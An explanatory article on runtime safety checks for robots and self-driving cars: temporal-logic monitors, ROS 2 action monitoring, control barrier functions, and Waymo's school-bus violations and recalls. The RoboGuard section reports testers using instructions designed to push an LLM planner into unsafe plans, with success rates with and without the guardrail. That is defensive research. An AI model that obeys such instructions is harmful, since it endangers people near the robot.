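Software can check a command against a force limit before the command takes effect, without predicting whether the whole task will succeed. Engineers can write similar rules about where a robot goes, how fast it drives and the order in which it does things.

A hospital robot with wheels and an arm might be told, "Take this box to the nurses' desk on the ward." A language model turns the instruction into a plan: drive to the ward door, check that the doorway is clear, drive through to the desk and put the box down. Motion software then turns the driving steps into wheel speeds. One check can examine the plan before the robot sets off, and another can examine every speed command before it reaches the motors.

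### Rules about the order of events

Suppose the hospital's rule is that the robot must never enter the ward until it has confirmed that the door is clear. Engineers can write this in linear temporal logic, which Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, explain with the example of a robot patrolling a building. The logic starts from statements that are true or false at any moment, such as "the robot is in the ward", and adds operators for time. The main ones are "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U). The ward rule becomes

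¬enter U clear

where ¬ means "not", *enter* means that the robot is in the ward, and *clear* means that it has confirmed the door is clear. (Strictly, this "until" also requires the confirmation to come at some point. To allow for a robot that waits outside for ever, engineers can add "or always ¬enter".)

The logic describes runs that never end, but a monitor has only the events so far, called a trace. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) analyses a version with three possible verdicts. A rule is satisfied if it will hold however the trace continues, violated if it will fail however the trace continues, and undecided otherwise. One way to compute the verdict is to replace the rule, after each event, with what the remaining events must satisfy.

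| Latest event | What remains of the rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leaves the storeroom | Do not enter until clear | Undecided |
| Robot reaches the ward door | Do not enter until clear | Undecided |
| Camera confirms the doorway is clear | Nothing | Satisfied |
| Robot enters the ward | Nothing | Satisfied |

If the robot entered without the confirmation, the verdict would change permanently to "violated". Amjad and her co-authors proved, with a computer checking the proofs, that this rewriting gives the right verdicts if the software simplifies the remaining formula well enough. Simplification matters because a rule such as "eventually the light is on, or eventually it is off" is certain to hold from the start, although each half is undecided.

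*Satisfied* and *violated* are both final. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) represents a monitor as a set of states and calls these two "trap" states, because the monitor can never leave them. This causes a problem for the ward rule. After the first confirmation the verdict is "satisfied" for good, so the monitor will raise no alarm if a porter then parks a trolley in the doorway, or if the robot comes back an hour later and drives straight in. A better rule is

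G(enter_request ⇒ clear)

which means that whenever the robot asks to enter, the door must be clear at that moment. This rule can never reach "satisfied", because the next request might break it. "Undecided" is then the normal verdict and means only that nothing has gone wrong yet.

By contrast, the rule "eventually reach the desk" can never be violated, however late the robot is, because it might still arrive. A rule that every call from a nurse must eventually get a response can never be confirmed or violated, whatever happens. Signal temporal logic solves this with deadlines, so a rule requiring a response within 60 seconds is violated as soon as 60 seconds pass without one.

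It is easy to write the wrong formula. In one of their examples, Tumova and her co-authors want the robot to avoid an epoxy floor and write ¬G epoxy, which means "not always on the epoxy". A robot could satisfy that by driving on the epoxy and leaving it once. They need G¬epoxy, which means "always not on the epoxy".

Software can also run a monitor over a plan as if its steps had already happened. If the language model leaves out the door check, the monitor returns "violated" before the robot leaves the storeroom.

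### Stopping a request inside a running robot

Conflicts can still arise while a robot carries out a good plan, because separate programs usually control the wheels and the arm. Many robots connect such programs through ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System, which treats a long task such as "drive to the door" as an "action". One program, the client, sends a goal to another, the server, which accepts or refuses it and reports progress if it accepts. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends an existing monitoring tool, ROSMonitoring, to cover these actions.

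ROS 2 splits each action across five channels, and the tool intercepts all of them:

- sending a goal and accepting or refusing it
- requesting and returning the final result
- cancelling a goal
- feedback on progress
- the status of current and recent goals.

Each goal has an identifier, which the monitor uses to match messages from different channels. The monitor sends every message to a separate program, called an oracle, that checks it against the rules, and holds the message until the oracle replies.

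When the monitor blocks a forbidden goal, it sends the client a refusal in the server's place, because the client would otherwise keep waiting for an answer. If the server has already accepted the goal, the monitor has to cancel it. When a progress report reveals a violation, the monitor withholds the report and also tries to cancel the goal, because withholding the report alone would leave the robot moving. The monitor can also withhold a result or mark it as aborted. It can refuse a request to cancel too, so a badly written rule could block an attempt to stop the robot, which is a good reason to keep the emergency stop on a separate circuit.

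The demonstration used a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. Standard packages controlled driving and arm movements separately, and neither had full information about the other's actions. The rules allowed the robot to start driving only with its arm folded or in a carrying position, and prohibited new arm movements and gripper openings during a drive. In one test, the robot was in the middle of a five-metre drive when it received a request to move its arm. The arm moved when there was no monitor, but with the monitor it stayed folded and the drive continued. In the other test, the robot had carried a box two metres when it received a request to open its gripper. It dropped the box without the monitor and kept hold of it with the monitor.

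These two staged runs show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure its error rates. Neither run included a forbidden attempt to start driving, which is the case most like the ward rule.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured the delay from monitoring with a much simpler action, computing a sequence of numbers. Their oracle approved everything, so the figures exclude the time needed to evaluate real rules. With one client and one server, monitoring added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action. Across 7,600 combinations of settings, the median slowdown was 6.52 times. In the largest test, 400 actions took 8.8 seconds with monitoring and 0.9 seconds without it.

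The slowdown looks large mainly because the unmonitored actions took only about two milliseconds each. A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels about one centimetre in 8 milliseconds, so a delay of that size hardly matters at the start of a drive, but it would matter for wheel commands sent every 10 milliseconds. A robot pursuing several goals at once might also wait longer, because all the messages share one connection to the oracle. The tests ran only one goal at a time.

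### Deriving the rules from the scene

Somebody still has to write the rules, and a hospital has many doors, trolleys and restricted rooms. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe RoboGuard, which gives much of this work to a language model. It has four steps:

1. Before deployment, a designer writes general rules in plain language, such as "do not harm people", and describes what the robot can do.
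2. As the robot moves around, it builds a scene graph, a map that lists regions and objects and records which regions connect and where each object can be reached.
3. A language model separate from the planner applies each general rule to the graph and writes specific rules in temporal logic. It never receives the user's instructions, so nothing in them can directly change the rules.
4. Conventional software checks the proposed plan against these rules. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with one based on the safety rules alone.

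RoboGuard's rules change with the scene. In one test, the robot's map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. When the robot found a person, RoboGuard added a rule that stopped it from driving into them.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the fourth step always produces a plan that obeys the specific rules, whatever the planner proposed. The proof does not cover the third step, where the language model may write the wrong rules or leave one out.

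The team used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to plan and to write the rules. The general rules covered privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas. As a worst case, the testers gave the planner instructions designed to produce unsafe plans. In simulation, the most effective of these instructions led the unprotected robot to carry out an unsafe plan in 92.3 per cent of attempts. RoboGuard reduced the rate to 2.3 per cent. It rose to 5.2 per cent when the testers had access to RoboGuard's internal state. RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks.

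On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 unsafe plans and allowed all ten safe tasks. With only 35 unsafe plans tested, its true failure rate on such plans could still be about 8 per cent.

Having the language model reason step by step reduced the share of attempts in which unsafe plans got through from 12.8 per cent to 4.3 per cent in one set of tests. The remaining failures came from missing rules. Some involved objects with more than one use, such as a hammer that could be a tool or a weapon, and others needed complicated rules about time. The ward rule is about the order of events, so a designer would be wise to write it by hand.

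### The smallest safe change to a motion

Suppose the plan passes and the robot is approaching the ward door. Its motion software now commands a speed of 1.2 metres per second. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review by the head of a company in this field, gives the clear distance that a robot needs as

d_stop = vτ + v²/(2a) + m

which adds a safety margin m to the delivery robot's stopping distance at speed v. In Or's example, the delay τ is 0.25 seconds, the deceleration a is 1.6 metres per second squared and the margin is 0.2 metres. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot needs 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres.

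If only 0.8 metres are clear, the command is too fast. A Simplex system would hand control to a backup. A safety filter keeps the original controller in charge and changes the command as little as possible:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to the safety constraints

where u_policy is the command from the policy and u is the command that reaches the motors. In this case the filter looks for the highest speed that satisfies

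0.25v + v²/3.2 + 0.2 ≤ 0.8

which is about 1.04 metres per second. It would pass a command of 0.9 unchanged.

The calculation works if the robot is still speeding up. If it is already moving at 1.2 metres per second, it cannot drop to 1.04 instantly, and even with full braking it needs 0.75 metres to stop. That leaves 5 centimetres instead of the intended 20, so the filter has to start slowing the robot earlier.

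Control barrier functions provide a way to do this. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive whenever the machine is safe. For the hospital robot, h can be the clear distance minus d_stop, or the distance it has to spare. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. In words, the robot may use up its spare distance, but it must do so more slowly as less remains, and it must stop doing so when none is left. If the robot starts with h at or above zero and always meets the condition, h never becomes negative.

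The idea goes back to a theorem from the 1940s that restricts ḣ only at the boundary of the safe set, where h is zero. Some later methods required ḣ to be at least zero everywhere, which would prevent the hospital robot from ever using up spare distance to approach the door. The modern condition avoids this unnecessary restriction, as Ames and colleagues explain, and also drives the machine back towards the safe set if noise or a modelling error pushes it out.

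With α(h) = kh, the condition for the hospital robot becomes a limit on its acceleration:

acceleration ≤ (kh − v) / (τ + v/a)

The table shows the limit when the robot is moving at 1 metre per second and k is 1 per second. Negative values mean the robot must brake.

| Clear distance | Spare distance h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.50 m | 1.74 m | 0.84 m/s² |
| 2.00 m | 1.24 m | 0.27 m/s² |
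| 1.50 m | 0.74 m | −0.30 m/s² |
| 1.00 m | 0.24 m | −0.87 m/s² |
| 0.76 m | 0 m | −1.14 m/s² |

The brakes can slow the robot at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it can always comply. At this speed, it has to start braking 1.76 metres from the obstacle. Doubling k would reduce that distance to 1.26 metres, which saves time but leaves less room to react to anything unexpected.

A filter can also keep a robot safe but prevent it from completing its task. If a trolley stands directly in front of the robot, the smallest safe change may be to remove the forward motion, with no preference for going left or right, so the robot stays where it is. *BIG-CBF* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by simulating six simple behaviours, such as passing on the left or giving way, and choosing one before the filter acts. In a comparison covering 3,600 simulated episodes, this method completed 99.78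 per cent of its tasks, more than any other method tested. A real robot then completed 15 runs without touching anything.

### When both checks rely on the same wrong map

Now suppose someone has parked a trolley in the ward doorway, 0.8 metres in front of the robot, but the map is out of date and shows 1.5 metres clear. The plan monitor takes the value of *clear* from the map, so the ward rule holds. The robot needs 0.95 metres and the map shows 1.5, so the filter passes the command of 1.2 metres per second unchanged. Once the robot is moving at that speed, 0.8 metres from the trolley, it must correct the map within about 40 milliseconds to avoid a collision.

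Both checks worked as designed, but they depend on the same estimate of the scene, so they are not two independent reasons for confidence. In a similar warehouse failure that Or describes, a robot with an out-of-date map takes a shortcut down a blocked aisle. The robot passes both checks because the instruction is harmless and the speed is acceptable for the distance on the map. RoboGuard has the same weakness, and its developers list an accurate model of the surroundings as a requirement.

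The filter could subtract an allowance for error from the reported distance. To prevent a collision with this trolley, the allowance would have to be 0.7 metres. The filter would then treat the reported 1.5 metres as 0.8 and limit the robot's speed to 1.04 metres per second. But with the same allowance everywhere, the robot would stop 0.9 metres short of every obstacle, including the nurses' desk where it is supposed to put down the box.

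BIG-CBF calculates a separate allowance for each obstacle. It adds up the relative movement during the delay, the uncertainty about where the obstacle is going, the robot's error in carrying out commands, and the movement between commands. The protection holds only if the total is at least as large as the real error. The software cannot calculate an allowance for a trolley that is missing from the map.

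*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) describes a method that starts with a large margin and reduces it as evidence accumulates. After each step, the software measures how far h has fallen below its predicted value. Each smaller candidate margin has a score that starts at 1. In the paper's worked example, the score rises by 5 per cent when the shortfall stays within that margin and falls by 45 per cent when it does not. If the shortfall exceeded the margin at least 10 per cent of the time, the score would have at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. A score of 20, which takes at least 62 steps, is therefore good evidence that the margin was large enough at some point. The method adds a buffer in case conditions have since worsened.

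In a simulated maze, a robot with no margin finished in 48.7 seconds but broke the barrier condition 24.9 per cent of the time. Breaking the condition does not necessarily mean hitting a wall. With the largest margin, the robot never broke the condition and took 54.4 seconds. One version that adapted its margin used about half the largest margin on average, took 51.3 seconds and broke the condition 7.4 per cent of the time. The loose target allowed a 30 per cent risk of breaking the condition at each step.

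This method measures errors in predicting the robot's motion and would not detect the trolley. If the software calculates both the predicted and the observed h from the same wrong map, the two values will agree. The scores would then rise and the margin could shrink while the robot drove towards an obstacle missing from the map.

Other filters deal with particular gaps in what a robot knows. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) adds a second constraint at the edge of the area a robot has mapped so far, and a drone with this filter touched no obstacles in several indoor flights. In *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) handle an unknown and changing number of moving objects and test their filter on a real robot under water. Neither filter addresses the problem at the ward doorway, which was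 on the map and marked as empty.

A time limit is probably a better remedy for an out-of-date map than a wider margin. The monitor could accept *clear* only if a sensor had observed the doorway within the last half-second, and otherwise treat the doorway as blocked. That would guard against the trolley without making the robot keep its distance from the desk, but it would not help with a closed glass door.

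### Harms that are hard to write as rules

Even with a perfect map, the filter accounts only for what h measures. If h measures only distance to obstacles, the filter can let a robot drive across a wet floor or between two traffic cones that mark a closed corridor. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system from some of RoboGuard's developers that tries to turn such cues into limits on motion. A vision-language model examines the camera image and writes short statements such as AROUND(wet floor sign) or BETWEEN(cones). A second model finds these objects in the image, and software marks the corresponding areas on a grid as unsafe. A barrier-function filter then keeps the robot out of those areas.

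The team compared four versions in simulated warehouses, hospitals and residential streets. Half of the 60 trials sent the robot towards a hazard that ordinary obstacle avoidance would not recognise, and the other half were safe tasks that the filter should have allowed.

| Source of the rules | Hazards avoided | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle distances only | 0% | 100% |
| Rules written before the trip | 16.6% | 93.3% |
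| CORE, from camera images | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| Correct rules supplied by people | 96.6% | 100% |

On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 86.6 per cent of trials. In both settings, every failure came from choosing the wrong rule or locating it wrongly, and none came from the filter.

In some of the simulated failures, the model recognised the hazard too late. It took 4.1 seconds per image. At 1.2 metres per second, the hospital robot would travel almost five metres in that time, far more than the 0.95 metres it needs to stop. A robot that relies on a model this slow would have to drive more slowly or look much further ahead.

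Other harms depend on facts that nobody thought to include. Paltrinieri and Ferrando give the example of a robot that has finished a grasp but is still holding a fixed handle. A rule that checks only for active arm movements would let the robot drive away and pull on the handle. Once somebody has thought of the problem, an engineer can add the condition "the gripper is empty or holding a loose object". It is harder to define when a robot is frightening a confused patient or standing where it can overhear a private conversation. Reference pictures, which Kapoor and colleagues use in place of exact definitions, may help with visible conditions, but a private conversation may look like any other.

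CORE's developers also calculated a guarantee that allows for missed hazards. They assumed that a hazard the model misses in one image is likely to be missed in the next, and set aside a third of the permitted risk for scenes in which the model cannot recognise the danger. By their calculation, the robot should stay out of unsafe areas on at least 90 per cent of trips, provided the model is as accurate in new places as it was when they measured it. That guarantee would still allow a hospital robot making 100 deliveries a day to enter unsafe areas on ten of them.

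## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

A robot can perceive a scene correctly, follow sensible rules and still do something dangerous because it ranks two of them in the wrong order. This happened in autumn 2025 to robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side, is extended. Waymo's cars normally did so, but Waymo had also designed them to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses.

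Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA on 10 December, explains how the two aims conflicted. A car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. It then moved off to clear the way while the bus's signals were still active.

The feature for priority vehicles already existed, but according to Waymo, the problem began only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached the fleet widely in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes wrongly classified robotaxis that had stopped for school buses as being in the way.

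Waymo's system passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Those miles were driven with earlier software, so they could not have revealed a fault introduced in August. Phil Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist and Waymo critic, argues that new failures of this kind undermine safety claims based on accumulated miles (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

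### Why a perception monitor would have raised no alarm

In the recalled behaviour, the car had already slowed or stopped for the bus, so it had evidently detected the bus. Waymo reported that the sensors kept working fully while the car drove past. The camera and the lidar would have given matching positions for the bus, and a detector like Tesla's would have flagged nothing wrong with the images. The mistake came later, in predicting what the bus was about to do and choosing whether to wait or move.

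A monitor that checked the prediction against what the bus did next would not have helped much, because a bus stays still whether it is loading children or blocked by a car.

A rule about the car's own motion would work better. In the notation used for the hospital robot, it might be

G(stopped_for_bus ⇒ (¬move U signals_off))

which means that whenever the car has stopped for a bus with active signals, it must not move until the signals are off. A monitor between the planner and the wheels could enforce this whatever the planner's reason for moving. It would rely on the same perception as the planner, but in this case the perception was good enough. Waymo's remedy has a similar effect, because the updated software no longer ranks clearing the way above staying still for the bus.

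The rule needs exceptions, since state laws differ on roads with four lanes or a median. It also fails if the car never detects the signals, which may have happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA, the car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus, paused, drove round the front of the bus near students getting off, and then passed the stop arm on the far side. Waymo said the car could not see the stop sign or the flashing lights, according to a reposted news article, *Waymo probed by National Transportation Safety Board over illegal school bus behavior*.

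A bus can block a car's view of the bus's own signals, but this bus had also extended a crossing arm at its front, and the car passed that too. A cautious system could treat the signals of any stationary school bus as active until it has a clear view of them.

### Who noticed, and who counted

Waymo traces the recalled behaviour to an event found by its field monitoring, the company's review of how its cars drive in service. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm retracted. The Atlanta incident happened on the same date, but Waymo's filing gives no location, so the two may or may not be the same event. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October.

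In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. A company committee approved an urgent update on 30 October, and the cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event.

Meanwhile, the Austin school district in Texas was collecting evidence independently of Waymo, using bus cameras that film vehicles passing while the stop arms are out. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

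Five of the 19 incidents came after 5 November, the day Waymo told the district in writing that software updates were in place. The rollout had only begun that day, so some of the five cars may still have been running the old software. Bus camera footage doesn't show which version a car was running.

The published counts differ because they are based on different definitions and periods. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives later figures from the Austin and Atlanta school districts.

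| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Police citations linked to the recalled behaviour | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin ISD | Violations around its buses | Start of school year to 20 November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin school district, in Blad | Violations around its buses | Start of school year to January 2026 | 23 |
| Atlanta schools, in Blad | Violations around their buses | May 2025 to January 2026 | 9 |

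Atlanta's count starts in May, so any violation there before late August must have had a different cause from the one in the recall. The count probably also misses more violations than Austin's. Koopman points out that reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing a violation as it happens, and that Austin supplied most of the evidence because it had cameras. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he argues that the recorded violations are probably a small fraction of the total. Los Angeles schools told Blad that they had no documented incidents, which is reassuring only if someone was able to document them.

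On 24 November NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during school hours, had a fix and would file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December. The recall put the November fix on the official record but didn't change any cars, because all 3,067 vehicles it covered already had the update.

Waymo also ran tests with the district. School Transportation News reports that in early December Waymo brought two cars to a district car park for a four-hour session with seven school buses from different manufacturers, which the district provided. The official who arranged it said there were "another two or three violations" after the session. A car park is a good place to record how different buses' lights look, but it lacks the passing traffic that complicated the next well-documented incident.

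### A remote worker answers "No"

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed what happened next from video evidence in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

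An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan. Another car passed, and the worker replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

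The car used its fallback sensibly until it received the reply. It had reached a safe state, waiting there did little harm, and it asked for help with something it was unsure about. The weak point was the condition for leaving the safe state, which in this case was a one-word reply from one person.

Waymo calls this kind of help "advice", and has stressed in *Advice, not control* (2026) and in letters to Congress that its remote workers do not drive the cars. Waymo also told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, for the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that the car's software can reject the workers' suggestions. The senator's staff think the Austin incident casts doubt on that protection, since the car followed wrong advice about a bus directly in front of it. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman objects to Waymo's description of a worker's answer as "just one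 additional input", noting that an accelerator pedal has also been just one input to a car's computer for decades.

How much weight the software should give a "No" depends on what it already knows. Suppose the car's own perception puts the probability of active signals at 90 per cent, and remote workers answer such questions correctly 98 per cent of the time. (Both figures are invented for this example.) After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still

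(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.155

or nearly one in six, which is far too high for driving past children. A second "No" from another worker would bring it below half a per cent, but only if the two workers' mistakes were independent, which is doubtful when both look at the same poor image.

A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past a bus that is loading passengers rather than making it wait for one that isn't. A safer design would let a single "Yes" hold the car but require more evidence before a "No" could release it.

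Nobody has publicly explained why the worker made the mistake. Markey's staff ask whether slow communications gave the worker outdated information. Delay alone seems unlikely to explain the mistake, because Waymo put the one-way delay to its US workers at 150 milliseconds, and the bus had its signals on long enough for several cars to pass. The staff's concern about Waymo's overseas workers, who need a local driving licence but not a US one, doesn't directly apply because this worker was in Michigan.

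Workload is another possibility. Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If all the cars were on the road, each needed help once an hour and each request took 20 seconds to answer, the workers would be busy 24 per cent of the time. At four requests per car an hour, they would be busy 95 per cent of the time, and some cars would have to wait. All seven companies that Markey's office contacted, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their cars need help, so outsiders cannot tell which rate is closer to the truth.

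The other drivers may also have contributed. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo car's question, but the NTSB's account gives only the order of events. If the software took the passing traffic as evidence that the signals were off, it was relying on drivers who were passing illegally.

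### Checking whether the fix worked

The January car moved because a person told it that the signals were off, not because it calculated that it was in the bus's way. Waymo's update could therefore have completely fixed the recalled fault without preventing this violation, so a count of violations alone cannot show whether the update fixed that fault.

Blad describes another incident on 19 December, when a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. The NTSB mentions one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. It later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

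On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess whether the software update was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also notes that a query is not a finding that the update failed.

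"A majority" is less damning than it sounds because the two periods are very unequal in length. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the rollout. Roughly 35 weeks of school passed between then and the opening of the query. If the count covers both periods in full, most incidents would fall in the second even if the weekly rate had dropped by almost three-quarters.

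Austin's figures point to an improvement. The district had counted 19 violations by 20 November and 23 by late January, with about six weeks of school in between. At the earlier average of 1.5 a week, there would have been about nine more instead of four, and the chance of four or fewer would have been about 5 per cent. This supports Waymo's statement to The Independent that it had seen "material improvement". But the calculation assumes that Waymo's cars met as many school buses as before, and the violations had not stopped.

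In response to the query, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because a citation requires somebody to record the violation, report it and persuade the police to act. School buses also run much less over the summer.

NHTSA needs Waymo's data to find out why the later violations happened. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked for the software version in each incident and for video from at least 30 seconds before the violation to 30 seconds after it. It also asked for the video to be synchronised with the car's planned path and its predictions of how other road users would move, which could show whether a car had again predicted that the bus was waiting for it. The agency also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school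 bus, because that number is needed to calculate a violation rate.

### When a fleet should stand down

In its November letter, the Austin district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. This would have removed about eight hours a day from the cars' operating domain. The district's police chief told WSMV that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and "respectfully declined" (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025).

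In its defence, Waymo reported no collisions from the recalled behaviour. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses a week, and did so better than human drivers. The company also told CBS News that its cars had five times fewer injury-related crashes than human drivers, and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. If those figures are right, replacing Waymo's cars with human drivers for eight hours a day could cause more injuries than it prevented. A reader who commented on Koopman's article similarly asked whether rare failures are acceptable if they come with many fewer deaths.

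Blad cites a survey-based estimate that human drivers in the United States illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year. But Koopman roughly calculates that Waymo's rate of such violations was perhaps ten times worse. Waymo claims the opposite, and the dispute will probably last until the company publishes how many stopped buses its cars meet and how often they pass them.

A good overall record is also a weak reason to leave a known fault on the road if a less disruptive measure than halting the service is available. Koopman lists two such measures, putting safety drivers in the cars and using bus-tracking software to keep the cars away from buses. With safety drivers on board, Waymo could have tested the fix in ordinary traffic. If violations had continued at 1.5 a week, the chance of seeing none in two weeks of school would have been e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, so two weeks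 in which the drivers never had to intervene would have been good evidence of improvement in Austin.

Koopman also proposes a version of the points system for human driving licences, under which repeated dangerous violations would force a fleet to stop operating or to avoid the conditions in which they occur. Pickford, a district official, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that ticketed human drivers tend not to reoffend, whereas "The Waymos were not learning". Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so a new violation by a different car is closer to a repeat offence than to another driver's first mistake.

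### California closes the freeways to Waymo

The Austin district could only ask Waymo to stop. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, can require it to. The DMV barred Waymo's autonomous vehicles from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026.

According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, three of the cars had just entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to drive around a traffic break, in which the highway patrol holds back the vehicles behind it. The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were there. The restriction remains until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

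Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving, then introduced measures to help the cars recognise closures better. After these changes, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributed this to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The software may therefore have put a real but less important concern first, as it may have with the school buses.

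Waymo restricted freeway driving again after the May events, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Within months of declining Austin's request, it had twice chosen to stop driving in part of its operating domain while it worked on a fault. The filing lists no collisions in those events, so the absence of collisions in Austin is a less convincing reason for having continued there.

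Days after the DMV's order, Waymo filed two more recalls. According to the Machine Record, a register of robot incidents compiled from press reports, one covers cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them, and the other covers junctions where a person is directing traffic. Waymo called the recalls standard steps in its approach to safety. It said the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries and that a remedy was still in development.

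A ban on freeways is easy to enforce at runtime because a car needs only a map and its position to obey it. Obeying Austin's proposed hours would have required only a clock. A ban on entering construction zones is harder to enforce because it depends on recognising them, which the cars had failed to do. However, the freeway ban also rules out the many miles of freeway with no construction, and it shifts some of the risk to city streets, where cars that would have taken a freeway now encounter more pedestrians and school buses.

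## Three crashes and what the vehicles' logs left out

The investigations of Waymo's cars depend heavily on data that Waymo holds. Three older crashes give a better idea of how much such data can establish, because investigators or lawyers have reconstructed both what happened on the road and what the vehicle recorded. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot killed a woman in Key Largo, Florida. In 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving unit, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street.

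### Tempe: a pedestrian classified as a vehicle and a bicycle

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman at 39 miles an hour as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking down for about five of the six seconds before the crash.

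NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The changing classifications disrupted the software's predictions of movement. To predict where an object would go, the software combined its recent positions with a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time the class changed, the software ignored the earlier positions, which left it with a single position and no way to calculate a speed. An object classed as "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary.

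| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
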